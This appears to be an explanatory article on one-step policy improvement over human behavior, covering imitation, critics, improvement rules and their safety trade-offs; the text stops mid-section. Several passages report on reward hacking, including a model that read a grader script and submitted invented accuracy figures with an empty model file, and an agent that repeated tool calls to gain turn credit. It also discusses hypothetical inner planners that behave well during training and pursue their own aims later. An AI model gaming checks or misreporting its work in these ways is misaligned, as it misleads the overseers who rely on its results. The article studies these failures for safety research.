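# One-Step Policy Improvement over Human Behavior as Bounded Optimization

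## Imitation, evaluators and the idea of a bounded improvement

One-step policy improvement over human behavior first trains an AI system to predict people's actions from a record of what they did. An evaluator then scores the available actions, and training shifts the system toward the higher-scored ones once, then stops. The method goes further than imitation learning, which aims only to reproduce human behavior, but stops earlier than reinforcement learning, which usually keeps adjusting a system for as long as its score rises. It interests researchers who train robots and other controllers from fixed datasets, and AI safety researchers who want systems that do better than people without pursuing a goal as hard as possible.

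Take an assistant that handles the email of a freelance translator. At any moment it faces a *situation* (or state, written s): the unread messages, the earlier correspondence, the calendar. It picks an *action* (a), such as replying, archiving, or asking the translator what to do. A *policy* (π) gives the probability of each action in each situation, so π(a|s) might be 0.6 for a prompt apology when a client complains about a late delivery. A *reward* (r) is a number for how good the immediate result of an action was, and the *return* adds up the rewards from now on:

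r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is at most 1, and the smaller it is, the less later rewards count.

The translator is the *demonstrator*, the person whose recorded behavior the assistant starts from. The *human policy*, β, gives the probability that the translator takes each action in each situation. The *evaluator* scores actions. It can be a person, such as an overseer who judges the action itself (the idea behind approval-directed agents), a model of such judgements, or a *critic*, which uses data to estimate the long-run reward that follows an action.

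### Copying the person

Behavior cloning treats copying as ordinary supervised learning. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook, set out the procedure: collect demonstrations, choose a type of model, choose a loss that measures the gap between the model's actions and the demonstrator's, and adjust the model's parameters to shrink it. For a policy that outputs probabilities, the survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives the loss as the negative log-likelihood of the recorded actions:

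−Σ log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

This loss falls as the model puts more probability on what the translator did in each recorded situation. It doesn't use a reward, which helps when nobody can write down what good work is. The survey's example is how firmly to grasp a wet cup, and the right tone for an old client is probably no easier to specify.

The missing reward is also why someone might stop at copying. Training pushes the assistant only toward the translator's actions, so it doesn't push the copy to find actions the translator would not take, even if they would score well. Cohen and Hutter (2025) defend a strong version of this argument in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an extremely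 poor imitation of any human. They place the burden of proof on those who expect such an outcome from advanced imitators, and then respond to six arguments for expecting it.

Most of the six arguments involve part of the imitator taking over the whole. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has argued that a system able to simulate a person planning must contain the ability to plan, and in Cohen and Hutter's reconstruction this inner planner finds that controlling humans serves its ends best. They reply that a planning routine takes in a goal, the available actions and a model of their effects, and returns a plan, and that the argument gives no reason to think anything inside the imitator would carry the plan out. Another argument, which they adapt from work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, involves a hidden planner that imitates well during training to protect itself and follows its own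 aims afterwards. Cohen and Hutter answer that during training this planner would be useful only for approving the output of whatever part does the imitating. A constant "yes" would work equally well, so training should gradually remove the planner. They hedge this reply because it depends on the network's architecture.

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2022), by Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda, proves a formal result related to the basic argument. If an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, the theorem gives an upper bound on its probability when the paper's imitator acts instead. That imitator can query the demonstrator, though less and less often. Behavior cloning learns from a fixed record and makes no queries, so the theorem does not directly apply to it.

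The basic argument seems sound for good copies of people in the kinds of situations people have faced, but it is weaker elsewhere. No person has ever held total power over everyone else, so human records contain no evidence of how a person would use it, and a copy that gained such power would be extrapolating. The argument also concerns only extinction, so it doesn't rule out smaller harms, such as the careless emails that a faithful copy of a careless translator would send.

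Real copies are also imperfect. Small errors lead to unfamiliar situations, where the copy makes larger errors, a problem Gammelli and colleagues discuss as covariate shift. For example, a slightly wrong reply draws a confused answer of a kind the translator never had to handle, and the assistant's next reply is close to a guess. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the problem is milder when actions are discrete, as words are. The gap between training error and error in use then grows at most with the square of the number of decisions, whereas in continuous control, such as steering a robot arm, it can grow exponentially. So a copy may still do strange things by accident, even though nothing in its training rewards them.

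The most relevant drawback of imitation here is that a copy inherits the demonstrator's mistakes and is limited to roughly the demonstrator's skill. *DiscoDemo* (2026) describes a robot policy, trained on altered copies of human demonstrations, that could take a needlessly roundabout path around a banana before grasping it. In *Imitation Bootstrapped Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one of the authors demonstrated a task that involves keeping a ball off the walls while a partner pulls on it. Learners that used the human's demonstrations ended with lower returns than learners that used synthetic ones, in line with the human's lower skill. But the paper's own method, which adds reinforcement learning to the copied policy, outperformed the copied policy in every run after about 123,000 steps of practice. One demonstrator on one task is weak evidence about people in general, but the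 result does show that the limit came from copying rather than from the task.

### Pursuing the score

Full optimization looks for the policy with the highest expected return, without using the person as a standard. It can work well for email too. *How to Train Your Agent* (Corbitt, 2025) describes how the company OpenPipe used reinforcement learning to train an email assistant from a small open model. The assistant reached 96% accuracy, compared with 90% for o3, then one of OpenAI's strongest models. But according to a summary by the software company ZenML, in an early experiment the developers gave partial credit for taking more turns, to encourage exploration, and the model learned to repeat its last tool call until it hit the turn limit.

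Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means scoring well with the evaluator through behavior its designers would reject if they understood it. The system need not intend it. An evaluator's score is the true value of an action plus some error, so a search for the highest score favors actions with large positive errors as well as actions that are truly good. A wider search finds more of these overrated actions. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) warn that even a reward that rarely departs from the designers' true aims can lead to very bad outcomes.

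Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, comes close to directly comparing training on demonstrations with reinforcement learning. The benchmark gives language models multi-step computer tasks with shortcuts available, such as reading files meant for the grader. Two of the 13 models tested, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, share a base model. V3's later training relied mainly on demonstrations, while R1-Zero was trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base model. V3 exploited a shortcut in 0.6% of runs and R1-Zero in 13.9%. In one run, R1-Zero was supposed to train and test a predictive model. It read the checking script, inferred that the script never loaded the model, and submitted invented accuracy figures with an empty model file.

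Thaman acknowledges that the comparison has limits. The two models differ in their whole later training, so the gap cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone. Two Claude models, which had reinforcement learning as one part of a broader training process, scored 0% on the standard tasks. V3's rate rose to 3.9% on harder versions, where the honest route took more work, so training on demonstrations did not rule the behavior out. Developers also cannot rely on asking a model whether it cheated. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (2026), models described their own attempted cheating as wrong less than half the time.

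### Value and advantage

A developer who wants to outperform the translator without searching freely for high scores can start with the translator's own record, which contains both good and bad work. Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini (2022), in *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that selecting the good behavior is enough to give a better policy than the one that produced the data, and that a learner can also combine good parts of different episodes. It is hard to tell good decisions from lucky ones, since a client may renew a contract the day after a curt reply for unrelated reasons. Value functions address this by averaging over the outcomes that tend to follow a decision.

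The *state value* V^π(s) is the expected return from situation s when policy π makes every decision. The *action value* Q^π(s, a) is the expected return when the first action is a and π makes every decision after that. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

A^π(s, a) = Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s)

Replacing π with the human policy gives the *human value function* Q^β(s, a), the expected return if the assistant takes action a in state s and the translator handles everything afterwards. V^β(s) is the average of Q^β(s, a) over the translator's choices, and an action has a positive advantage when its Q^β value is above that average.

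Suppose a client complains about a late delivery, and a critic gives these estimates:

| Action | β(a\|s) | Q^β(s, a) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apologize and give a new date | 0.6 | 6 | +0.9 |
| Leave it until tomorrow | 0.3 | 2 | −3.1 |
| Offer a discount | 0.1 | 9 | +3.9 |

The average, V^β(s), is 5.1. If the assistant leaves the message until tomorrow with probability 0.1 instead of 0.3, and offers a discount with probability 0.3 instead of 0.1, the expected return from this one decision rises to 6.5, provided the critic's estimates are accurate.

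### Zero, one or many steps

An *improvement step* is one round of estimating the value of the current policy and then shifting the policy toward higher-valued actions. With zero steps, the assistant is a behavior clone. With one step, it has shifted once, using Q^β. With many steps, each round estimates the value of the policy from the previous round and shifts it again, until the policy stops changing. *Offline RL Without Off-Policy Evaluation* (Brandfonbrener, Whitney and colleagues, 2021) organizes its algorithms this way, with behavior cloning as the baseline, K = 1 for a single step and K > 1 for several.

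The safety case for stopping after one improvement step depends on the evaluator making some errors. If its values were exact, there would be little reason to stop. Under the policy improvement theorem, as Gammelli and colleagues present it, a new policy is at least as good as the old one everywhere if its choices score at least V^π(s) under Q^π in every situation. Repeating the step then leads to the best possible policy.

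It also depends on where the evaluator is likely to be wrong. The translator produced the record, so it is direct evidence about Q^β. A second step needs the value of a policy that nobody has yet run, and the old record contains less evidence about that. Brandfonbrener and colleagues add that repeated optimization against the same estimates exploits their errors and amplifies them from one round to the next. This suggests testing the claim that one step gives some improvement over the person at a limited risk.

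### What "bounded" could mean

"Limited" can refer to at least three different quantities. The simplest is how far the assistant's probabilities are from the translator's. In the example, 0.2 of the probability shifted between options.

People usually care about the harm that a wrong evaluator can cause. Limiting how far a policy moves from human behavior limits this harm only if there is also a limit on how bad an action can be. Suppose the critic overrated the discount, because clients who get one learn to complain, and its true value is 1. The translator's own habits are then worth 4.3 in this situation and the shifted policy 4.1, which is a small loss. An assistant that always took the top-scored action would get 1. But if the discount broke an agreement with the agency that sends most of the work, and its true value was −100, the same shift of 0.2 would lower the value by 20.4.

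The remaining quantity is the length of the plans that get rewarded. Q^β includes consequences far into the future, but it is calculated as if the translator makes every later decision. If a scheme needs five carefully timed emails, the first gets no credit unless the translator would be likely to send the other four. After a second step, the estimate is calculated as if the improved assistant sends the next email, so longer schemes can get credit.

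Either limit can hold without the other. A single step of unrestricted size can change the policy a great deal by choosing the top-scored action in every situation, even though the evaluator's scores estimate what happens if the translator takes over immediately afterwards. The multi-step algorithms that Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe stay close to the human policy, but each further round scores actions by what the assistant itself will do next.

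## What one improvement step is, and how large it can be

Brandfonbrener and colleagues define the improvement step using a template that starts from a copy of the human policy, learned by behavior cloning, and then runs K rounds. In each round, an evaluation stage fits a critic to the current policy, and an improvement stage trains the policy to favor actions that the critic scores highly, usually with some pressure to stay near the copy. When K = 1, the procedure estimates Q^β once, trains the policy to convergence against that fixed estimate, and stops.

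The first evaluation is comparatively easy because the record contains what it needs. For each decision there is a situation, an action, a reward, the next situation s′ and the translator's next action a′. Training pushes the critic's estimate for that decision toward

r + γQ(s′, a′)

From the second round on, a′ has to come from the improved policy instead. If the assistant now offers discounts where the translator never did, the critic has to score emails that aren't in the record.

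### Gradient updates and lookahead

One improvement step consists of many gradient updates, the small adjustments that training makes to a network's parameters. In Brandfonbrener and colleagues' benchmark experiments, the one-step algorithm used 500,000 updates to copy the demonstrator, 2 million to fit the critic and 100,000 to improve the policy. Their multi-step algorithm started from the same copy and critic, then ran five rounds of 20,000 policy updates, each followed by 200,000 critic updates. A third version, the common actor-critic design, made two critic updates for every policy update. All three made 100,000 policy updates, but they differed in how often they updated the critic to evaluate the changed policy, which the one-step algorithm never did.

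In an improvement step, the assistant chooses an action for a single moment, but Q^β includes later rewards as well as the immediate one. This differs from *myopic optimization*, which trains each action only on its own immediate score.

Control theorists call the number of actions a planner chooses before handing over control its *lookahead*. An improvement step over the human policy has a lookahead of one, and must also score actions by Q^β. An assistant that picks the top action under some other value function isn't guaranteed to do at least as well as the translator.

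An example in *Most Likely Sequence Generation for n-Grams, Transformers, HMMs, and Markov Chains* (Li and Bertsekas, 2024) helps to separate lookahead from rounds. The task is to find a highly probable sequence of N moves among three states, starting from state 1. State 1 leads to itself with probability p and to state 2 with probability 1 − p. State 2 leads back to state 1 with probability p and to state 3 with probability 1 − p. State 3 leads only to itself. The base policy always takes the more likely move. Since p is above one half, it stays in state 1 and produces a sequence with probability pᴺ. The sequence that goes straight to state 3 and stays there has probability (1 − p)². If p is 0.6 and N is 100, this sequence has probability 0.16, while the base policy's has probability less than 10⁻²².

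After one improvement step, the policy still stays in state 1. The step evaluates the move to state 2 by assuming that the base policy acts from then on, and the base policy would go straight back. Optimizing over two actions before the base policy resumes finds the better route. A second improvement step finds it too, because the once-improved policy would continue from state 2 to state 3, and re-evaluation includes that in the value of moving to state 2. The five-email scheme from the previous section is a longer version of the same problem.

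### The policy improvement theorem

Repeating the step until nothing changes is called *policy iteration*. Howard introduced it in 1960 and, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recounts, proved that each round strictly increases the average reward unless the policy is already optimal. The result for a single round is the policy improvement theorem from the previous section. With Q^β(s, π) for the average of Q^β(s, a) when policy π picks the action, it becomes:

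If Q^β(s, π) ≥ V^β(s) in every situation s, then V^π(s) ≥ V^β(s) in every situation s.

The condition concerns a single decision, while the conclusion concerns a policy that makes every decision. To get from one to the other, suppose that the assistant handles one message and the translator handles the rest. By assumption, this is at least as good as the translator handling everything. Now let the assistant handle the next message too. The same assumption applies in the new situation, so the expected return again cannot fall. Continuing in this way gives a chain:

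V^β(s) ≤ E[r₀ + γV^β(s₁)] ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²V^β(s₂)] ≤ … ≤ V^π(s)

E is the average over what happens when the assistant acts. When γ is below 1 and rewards are bounded, the translator's remaining share shrinks to zero, leaving only the assistant's own return.

The theorem does not restrict the size of a step. *On the Complexity of Policy Iteration* (2013) includes a general version, in which changing the action in any non-empty set of situations where the change helps can only improve the policy. An assistant could change how it handles one kind of complaint or every email it sees, and either change would count as one step.

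### How much the step gains, and in what

The theorem doesn't give the amount of improvement. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, prove an exact formula for it, usually called the performance difference lemma. Let J(π) be the expected return of policy π from the usual starting situations, and let d^π describe how often π visits each situation, with later visits discounted. Then:

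J(π) − J(β) = 1/(1 − γ) × E[A^β(s, a)], with s drawn from d^π and a from π

The new policy's gain over the human policy is the human policy's advantage, averaged over the situations the new policy reaches and the actions it takes there, multiplied by 1/(1 − γ). The proof adds and subtracts V^β at each situation along the new policy's path. The intermediate values cancel, leaving V^β at the starting situation plus the sum of the discounted advantages.

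In the complaint example, the shift toward discounts raised the expected return from one decision by 1.4. If γ is 0.9 and the policy can gain as much at every later decision, the gains add up to ten times that, or 14.

Every quantity in the lemma is computed from the reward r, so the guarantee covers only the measured reward. Suppose r is the sum of what the translator really wants and a measurement error. Returns are sums of rewards, so the lemma applies to each part separately, and the measured gain is the real gain plus the gain in error. The theorem ensures only that this total isn't negative. If the reward leaves out the cost of discounts, so that a discount measured as worth 9 is really worth 1, then the measured gain of 1.4 on the complaint is a 1.6 gain in error minus a real loss of 0.2. A better critic would not fix this, because the critic is already accurate for the measured reward.

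The lemma also averages over the situations the *new* policy visits, while the record contains those the translator visited. The two sets are similar if the policy has changed little, so the size of the step matters.

### Rollout and Newton's method

When a simulator is available, an improvement step needs no trained critic. In a method called *rollout*, a program simulates each available action many times, letting the existing policy, called the *base policy*, make every later decision. It then takes the action with the best average result. *Handling Control System Optimality* (2026) describes rollout as "one-step policy iteration".

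Dimitri Bertsekas, who has studied rollout since the 1990s, argues that its gains over the base policy are often large. His explanation, in *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024), is that an improvement step is a step of Newton's method applied to Bellman's equation. Optimal values satisfy Bellman's equation when the value of each situation equals the best available sum of immediate reward and the discounted value of the next situation. Newton's method solves a curved equation by replacing the curve with its tangent line at the current guess and using the line's solution as the next guess.

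An improvement step corresponds fairly directly to a step of Newton's method. Bellman's equation is curved because it involves choosing the best action. Fixing the policy removes that choice and makes the equation a straight line. The improvement stage picks the policy whose line touches the curve at the current values, and solving the equation for that line gives the new policy's value.

Bertsekas illustrates this with a controller that keeps a quantity near zero. At each moment the controller applies a correction, and it pays for the square of the remaining distance plus the square of the correction. Setting every constant in Bertsekas's formulas to 1, and starting from a timid base policy that corrects a tenth of the distance each time, gives these results:

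| Policy | Share of distance corrected | Total cost | Cost above the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 10% | 5.316 | 3.698 |
| After one step | 84% | 1.752 | 0.134 |
| After two steps | 64% | 1.619 | 0.001 |
| Best possible | 62% | 1.618 | 0 |

The first step removes 96% of the avoidable cost. It also changes behavior far more than the second step and overshoots the best policy. Bertsekas notes that in problems of this type the curve is relatively flat where costs are above the optimum, so the result of one step doesn't depend much on how bad the base policy was.

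This is a reason to expect large first steps, but it doesn't prove that they always occur. *Warm-Start Actor-Critic* (2023) cautions that Bellman's equation may have kinks where no tangent exists, so standard results about Newton's method do not carry over directly. Bertsekas relies on extended versions of the method that tolerate kinks. *On-line Policy Iteration with Policy Switching for Markov Decision Processes* (2021) objects that the results for rollout are mainly experimental, and that the only guarantee is improvement over the base policy. The three-state example supports this objection, because the whole gain from state 1 came in the second step.

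That example was designed to make a single step fail, though, and Li and Bertsekas found much better results on randomly generated chains. They used 50 chains of 100 states, with five possible next states from each. Rollout closed roughly 60% to 90% of the gap between the base policy and the best possible sequence, and longer lookahead generally did better. A second round of rollout, with a lookahead of one in both rounds, brought a further substantial gain.

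### One step in backgammon

Tesauro and Galperin (1996) gave the clearest early demonstration of one improvement step in *On-line Policy Improvement using Monte-Carlo Search*. They had backgammon programs of varying strength choose their moves by rollout, with the original program as the base policy for both sides in the simulated games. They describe the method as basically a single step of policy iteration.

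Three of the base players, Lin-1, Lin-2 and Lin-3, were simple networks trained on a data set of expert play, which makes them rough imitators of people. Lin-1 played like a poor intermediate player. Lin-2 was the same network with random noise added, which left it at about a beginner's level, and Lin-3 had some extra hand-made inputs. The base players also included one that moved at random and two larger networks that had learned by playing against themselves. The stronger of these two, TD-Gammon, played at an advanced level even without searching ahead.

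Tesauro and Galperin measured strength in two ways. The three simple networks played thousands of games against TD-Gammon, with each win worth one to three points. All the players also chose moves in about 800 test positions for which earlier TD-Gammon rollouts had established the value of every legal move. A player's *loss* is the average number of points it gives up per move by not choosing the best one.

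| Base player | Points per game, before → after | Loss per move, before → after | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | not tested | 0.330 → 0.131 | 2.5 times |
| Lin-1 | −0.52 → −0.01 | 0.040 → 0.0124 | 3.2 times |
| Lin-2 | −0.65 → −0.02 | 0.0665 → 0.0175 | 3.8 times |
| Lin-3 | −0.32 → +0.04 | 0.0291 → 0.00749 | 3.9 times |
| Small self-taught network | not tested | 0.0152 → 0.00318 | 4.8 times |
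| TD-Gammon | not tested | 0.0120 → 0.00181 | 6.6 times |

One step made a beginner roughly equal to an advanced program. The results after the step have a statistical error of about 0.02 points per game, so Lin-1 and Lin-2 were indistinguishable from TD-Gammon, and Lin-3 was probably a little better. The size of the gains surprised Tesauro and Galperin, since theory guarantees some improvement but no particular amount. The starting point still mattered, since the random player after its step lost about twice as much per move as the beginner did before any improvement.

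The two self-taught networks were too slow to simulate whole games, so their rollouts stopped after 11 moves for the small network and 7 for TD-Gammon, and used the network's own estimate of the position reached. Tesauro and Galperin estimate that the best human players would lose 0.005 to 0.006 points per move on the same test, which suggests that both networks played better than the best humans after one step. They are wary of the TD-Gammon figure because TD-Gammon also produced the data used for grading. This problem is less likely to affect the small network's result, although that network used the same inputs as TD-Gammon. For the simple networks, the ranking from the test positions also held in games.

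The backgammon experiment had close to ideal conditions. The rules give a perfect simulator, so the program could measure the value of a move by playing on from it, sometimes tens of thousands of times for one decision. The points also measure exactly what a player wants. An email assistant has no simulator of clients and probably no complete measure of good work. The experiment is good evidence that one step can be large, but it doesn't show what happens when the evaluator is wrong.

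### A separate limit on strength

Setting K to 1 limits the procedure to one round of policy evaluation and improvement, but it doesn't limit how much the policy changes. For example, Tesauro and Galperin's program always played the move with the best average, however rarely the base player would have chosen it. A developer who wants a small change has to separately set the *step strength*, h, which controls how strongly one improvement step favors higher-scored actions. Every improvement rule that Brandfonbrener and colleagues test has such a setting.

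Kakade and Langford explain why a full-strength step is risky even when the reward is right. If the estimates of state value are wrong by at most ε, always taking the action that looks best can lower the true value by as much as 2γε/(1 − γ), which is 18 times ε when γ is 0.9. They propose mixing the old policy with the new one:

π_new = (1 − α)β + απ′

Here π′ is the policy that favors the top-scored actions, and α, between 0 and 1, plays the role of h. With α at 0.2, the assistant offers a discount with probability 0.28, apologizes with probability 0.48 and waits with probability 0.24. For a small enough α, the measured reward improves as long as π′ has a positive average advantage in the situations the old policy visits, even if π′ chooses badly in some of them.

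A limit on each decision constrains a long run of decisions less tightly. At α = 0.2, the probability that at least one of 20 emails came from π′ is about 99%. Even at α = 0.01, the probability for 100 emails is 63%. One unusual email can start the kind of covariate shift that affects imperfect copies.

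## Rules for shifting a policy toward better-scored actions

An improvement rule combines the human policy with the evaluator's scores to produce a new policy. The several rules researchers use differ most in how they treat actions that people rarely take but that score very well.

Suppose a client asks the translator how soon a long document could be ready. In 1,000 such recorded cases, the translator gave the usual timetable 700 times, offered to finish a little early 290 times, and promised the work by the next morning 10 times. The human probabilities are therefore 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. A critic scores these replies 0, 1 and 10, so the average score, V^β, is 0.39 and the advantages are −0.39, +0.61 and +9.61. The score of 10 for the overnight promise may be accurate, or it may reflect a few lucky cases, since it is based on only ten records.

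### Picking the best action, from all or from a sample

The *greedy choice* always takes the top-scored action:

π(a|s) = 1 if a has the highest Q^β(s, a), and 0 otherwise

In the example, the assistant promises overnight delivery every time. The greedy rule does not use the human probabilities, so it can choose an action that the translator has never taken. In *Relative Entropy Regularized Policy Iteration*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) mention the greedy choice as a valid improvement when the critic is accurate, but they deliberately make a smaller change in their own algorithm because critics make errors. The greedy rule has no strength setting, but Kakade and Langford's mixing proportion α can supply one. At α = 0.2, the overnight promise has a probability of about 0.21.

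*Best-of-N sampling* draws N actions from a copy of the human policy and takes the one with the highest score. Brandfonbrener and colleagues use it as one of their three improvement rules. The assistant promises overnight delivery whenever that reply appears at least once among the draws, which has probability

1 − (1 − 0.01)ᴺ

Best-of-N sampling draws N actions independently from the human policy β and takes the one with the highest score. With N = 1, this is plain imitation. If humans choose the best-scored action with probability 0.01, best-of-N chooses it with probability 1 − 0.99^N, which is about 0.10 for N = 10 and passes one half at N = 69. Each draw produces action a with probability β(a|s), so N draws can never raise that action's probability above N times β(a|s).

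A developer can also rank the human actions by score and choose at random from the top fraction. The top tenth of the translator's replies contains all the overnight promises, which make up 1% of replies, and enough early finishes to fill the other 9%. The probability of an overnight promise therefore rises from 0.01 to 0.10. This rule makes no action more than ten times as likely as before, which also limits the expected harm from a wrong evaluator.

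### Filtered imitation

A filter can do the selecting before training starts. Wang, Novikov and colleagues (2020), in *Critic Regularized Regression*, or CRR, describe a version that copies only the recorded actions with a positive advantage. It chooses the policy that maximizes

Σ 1[A(sᵢ, aᵢ) > 0] · log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. In the example, the filter discards the 700 usual timetables and the assistant imitates the other 300 replies. It offers an early finish with probability 0.967 and promises overnight delivery with probability 0.033. Among the replies that pass, the translator's own frequencies still decide.

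The cutoff controls how strict the filter is, and raising it from 0 to 1 would leave only the overnight promises. Wang and colleagues also test a stricter filter, which compares each recorded action with the best of several actions sampled from the policy instead of with their average. An average over a few samples can be too low by chance, which lets bad actions through.

### Exponential weighting

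Filtering treats an advantage of 0.61 and one of 9.61 alike. Exponential weighting uses the size of the advantage, and it follows from an explicit trade-off between gaining score and staying near the human policy. The trade-off measures distance by the *KL divergence*, a standard measure, in units called nats, of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

KL(π‖β) = Σ π(a|s) log[π(a|s)/β(a|s)]

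The sum runs over actions. In each situation, the rule picks the probabilities that maximize

Σ π(a|s) A(s, a) − (1/h) KL(π‖β)

The first term is the expected advantage. The second is a penalty of 1/h per nat for moving away from the human policy, so a larger step strength h reduces the penalty for a given move.

The probabilities must add up to 1. To enforce this, add the term λ(1 − Σ π(a|s)), where λ is a constant to be found, and set the derivative with respect to each π(a|s) to zero:

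A(s, a) − (1/h)[log π(a|s) − log β(a|s) + 1] − λ = 0

Solving for log π(a|s) gives

log π(a|s) = log β(a|s) + hA(s, a) − (1 + hλ)

The last bracket is the same for every action, so after exponentiating it only rescales the probabilities. The requirement that they add up to 1 fixes the scale:

π*(a|s) = β(a|s) exp(hA(s, a)) / Z(s), with Z(s) = Σ β(a|s) exp(hA(s, a))

Substituting π* back into the objective confirms that it is the maximizer. For any policy π, the objective equals (1/h)[log Z(s) − KL(π‖π*)]. KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so π* achieves a higher value than any other policy.

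Subtracting V^β from every score multiplies all the weights by the same factor, which cancels, so the raw scores give the same answer. At h = 0.1, the rule multiplies the human probabilities 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01 by 1, 1.11 and 2.72. After rescaling, the overnight promise has a probability of about 0.026. That probability rises to about 0.56 at h = 0.5, where the multiplier is 148, and to 0.99 at h = 1. As h approaches zero the policy returns to β, and as h grows it approaches the greedy choice among actions the translator sometimes takes.

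The value of h means little without the scale of the scores, because multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as multiplying h by ten. Unlike N in best-of-N, h does not cap how many times likelier an action can become. At h = 0.5, the overnight promise becomes 56 times as likely.

### Fitting the weighted policy by imitation

A program can easily reweight three replies directly, but it can't sum over every possible email or robot arm movement to find Z(s), so researchers train a network to approximate π*. *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, or AWR (Peng, Kumar and colleagues, 2019), does this with a small change to behavior cloning.

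They start from the performance difference lemma, averaged over the recorded situations, and limit the KL divergence to keep that approximation good. Having derived π*, they look for the network policy π with the smallest KL(π*‖π), averaged over the recorded situations. That is the same as maximizing the average of log π(a|s) over actions drawn from π*. The record contains actions drawn from β instead, but giving each one the weight π*(a|s)/β(a|s), which equals exp(hA(s, a))/Z(s), corrects for the difference. Leaving out Z(s) gives the AWR training objective:

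maximize Σ exp(hA(sᵢ, aᵢ)) · log π(aᵢ|sᵢ)

This is the behavior cloning loss with a weight on each record. At h = 0.5, one overnight promise counts as much as 148 usual timetables, so ten records out of 1,000 carry 56% of the total weight.

Leaving out Z(s) is harmless within a single situation, but it changes how much each situation counts in training. Wang and colleagues explain that Z(s) is hard to estimate from a fixed record, and that subtracting the state value approximately makes up for leaving it out. Without the subtraction, situations where every reply turns out well would dominate training. When Peng and colleagues weighted by raw returns instead, performance fell noticeably.

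They also cap the weights at 20, because very large weights destabilize training. This cap can matter as much as h. In the example, at h = 0.5, it would lower the probability of the overnight promise from 0.56 to 0.17. Their experiments use a setting equivalent to h = 20, which would be practically greedy on the example's scores without the cap. With the cap, both replies with positive advantages reach the maximum weight, and the result is almost the same as filtered imitation, with a probability of 0.033 for the overnight promise.

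AWR can also overweight lucky outcomes, because it estimates an action's advantage from the return that followed it in the record, whereas a critic would average over similar cases. Wang and colleagues give the example of a risky option that pays 0 or 1 with equal chance and a safe option that always pays 0.9, with the risky option in two-thirds of the records. Exponential weighting gives the lucky wins so much weight that AWR favors the risky option at every value of h. The probability of the safe option starts at 33%, peaks at 42% when h is about 2.2, and then falls. With accurate average values, the same rule would favor the safe option once h passed about 1.7.

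Weighted imitation can produce actions that nobody took. *Offline Reinforcement Learning via High-Fidelity Generative Behavior Modeling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2022) shows this with a simulated car that starts midway between two equally good destinations. The recorded drives go left or right. Many policies can represent only a single bell curve of actions, and a bell curve fitted to both directions is centered between them, so the car stays where it is.

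They train a more flexible model of the recorded behavior, draw a set of candidate actions from it, and choose one with probability proportional to exp(hQ(s, a)). As h grows, this approaches best-of-N sampling. With ten candidates, the probability of the overnight promise could never exceed 10%, however large h was.

### The same weights with a different critic

Several later methods keep the exponential formula but change what the critic estimates. When AWR trains on a fixed dataset, its critic estimates the value of the demonstrator's policy, so AWR takes one improvement step. *AWAC* (Nair, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimates the value of the policy being trained and updates that estimate as the policy changes, so it takes many steps. Nair and colleagues designed it for robots that start from recorded data and then keep learning by practice, and found that it learned simulated hand-manipulation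 tasks faster than AWR.

CRR also evaluates the current policy, in both its filtered and exponentially weighted versions. This makes the filter stricter as training goes on. In the example, once the assistant's average score passes 1, an early finish counts as below average and the filter removes it, leaving only the overnight promise even though the scores haven't changed. The exponential version doesn't tighten, because a change in the average scales all the weights by the same factor.

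*Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* (Kostrikov, Nair and Levine, 2021) introduces IQL, which trains the critic without a policy. The ordinary state value is the number that minimizes the average squared gap to the scores of the recorded actions. IQL weights each squared gap by τ when the score is above the estimate and by 1 − τ when it is below. At τ = 0.5 the estimate is the plain average, and the critic learns the human value function. A higher τ moves the estimate toward the score of the best recorded action. In the example, the value of the client's question is 0.39 at τ = 0.5, 1.10 at τ = 0.9 and 5.15 at τ = 0.99.

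These values then feed into the scores of earlier actions. At τ = 0.99, an email that leads to the client's question is scored as if the assistant would handle the question much better than the translator usually does. Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, the critic approaches the best value achievable with actions in the demonstrator's *support* (the actions with nonzero probability under β) as τ approaches 1. IQL then extracts a policy with a single round of exponential weighting, using scores that already reflect many steps of planning. *Whole-Body Mobile Manipulation using Offline Reinforcement Learning on Sub-optimal Controllers* (2026) uses the same critic and weighting to train a robot.

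Published scores are weak evidence about which of these methods has the better rule. Kang, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, raised CRR's total score on a set of simulated locomotion tasks by 33.8%, from 525 to 702, through implementation choices. The two that mattered most, using a pair of critics and normalizing the signals inside the networks, don't change the formula for the weights.

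### Guidance, a strength setting for use after training

Weighted imitation fixes h during training, so trying another value means training another policy. *Diffusion Guidance Is a Controllable Policy Improvement Operator* (Frans, Park and colleagues, 2025) avoids this retraining with *guidance*, a technique from image generation. Guidance works with diffusion policies and closely related models. A diffusion policy turns random noise into an action through a series of small corrections.

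Frans and colleagues label each recorded action as good if its advantage is at least zero, and as bad otherwise. They train one network to generate the recorded actions from the situation and the label, but hide the label in a tenth of the training examples. The network therefore learns to imitate both the demonstrator in general and the demonstrator's good actions. When the system runs, it computes a correction for each and combines them:

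correction = c_all + w(c_good − c_all)

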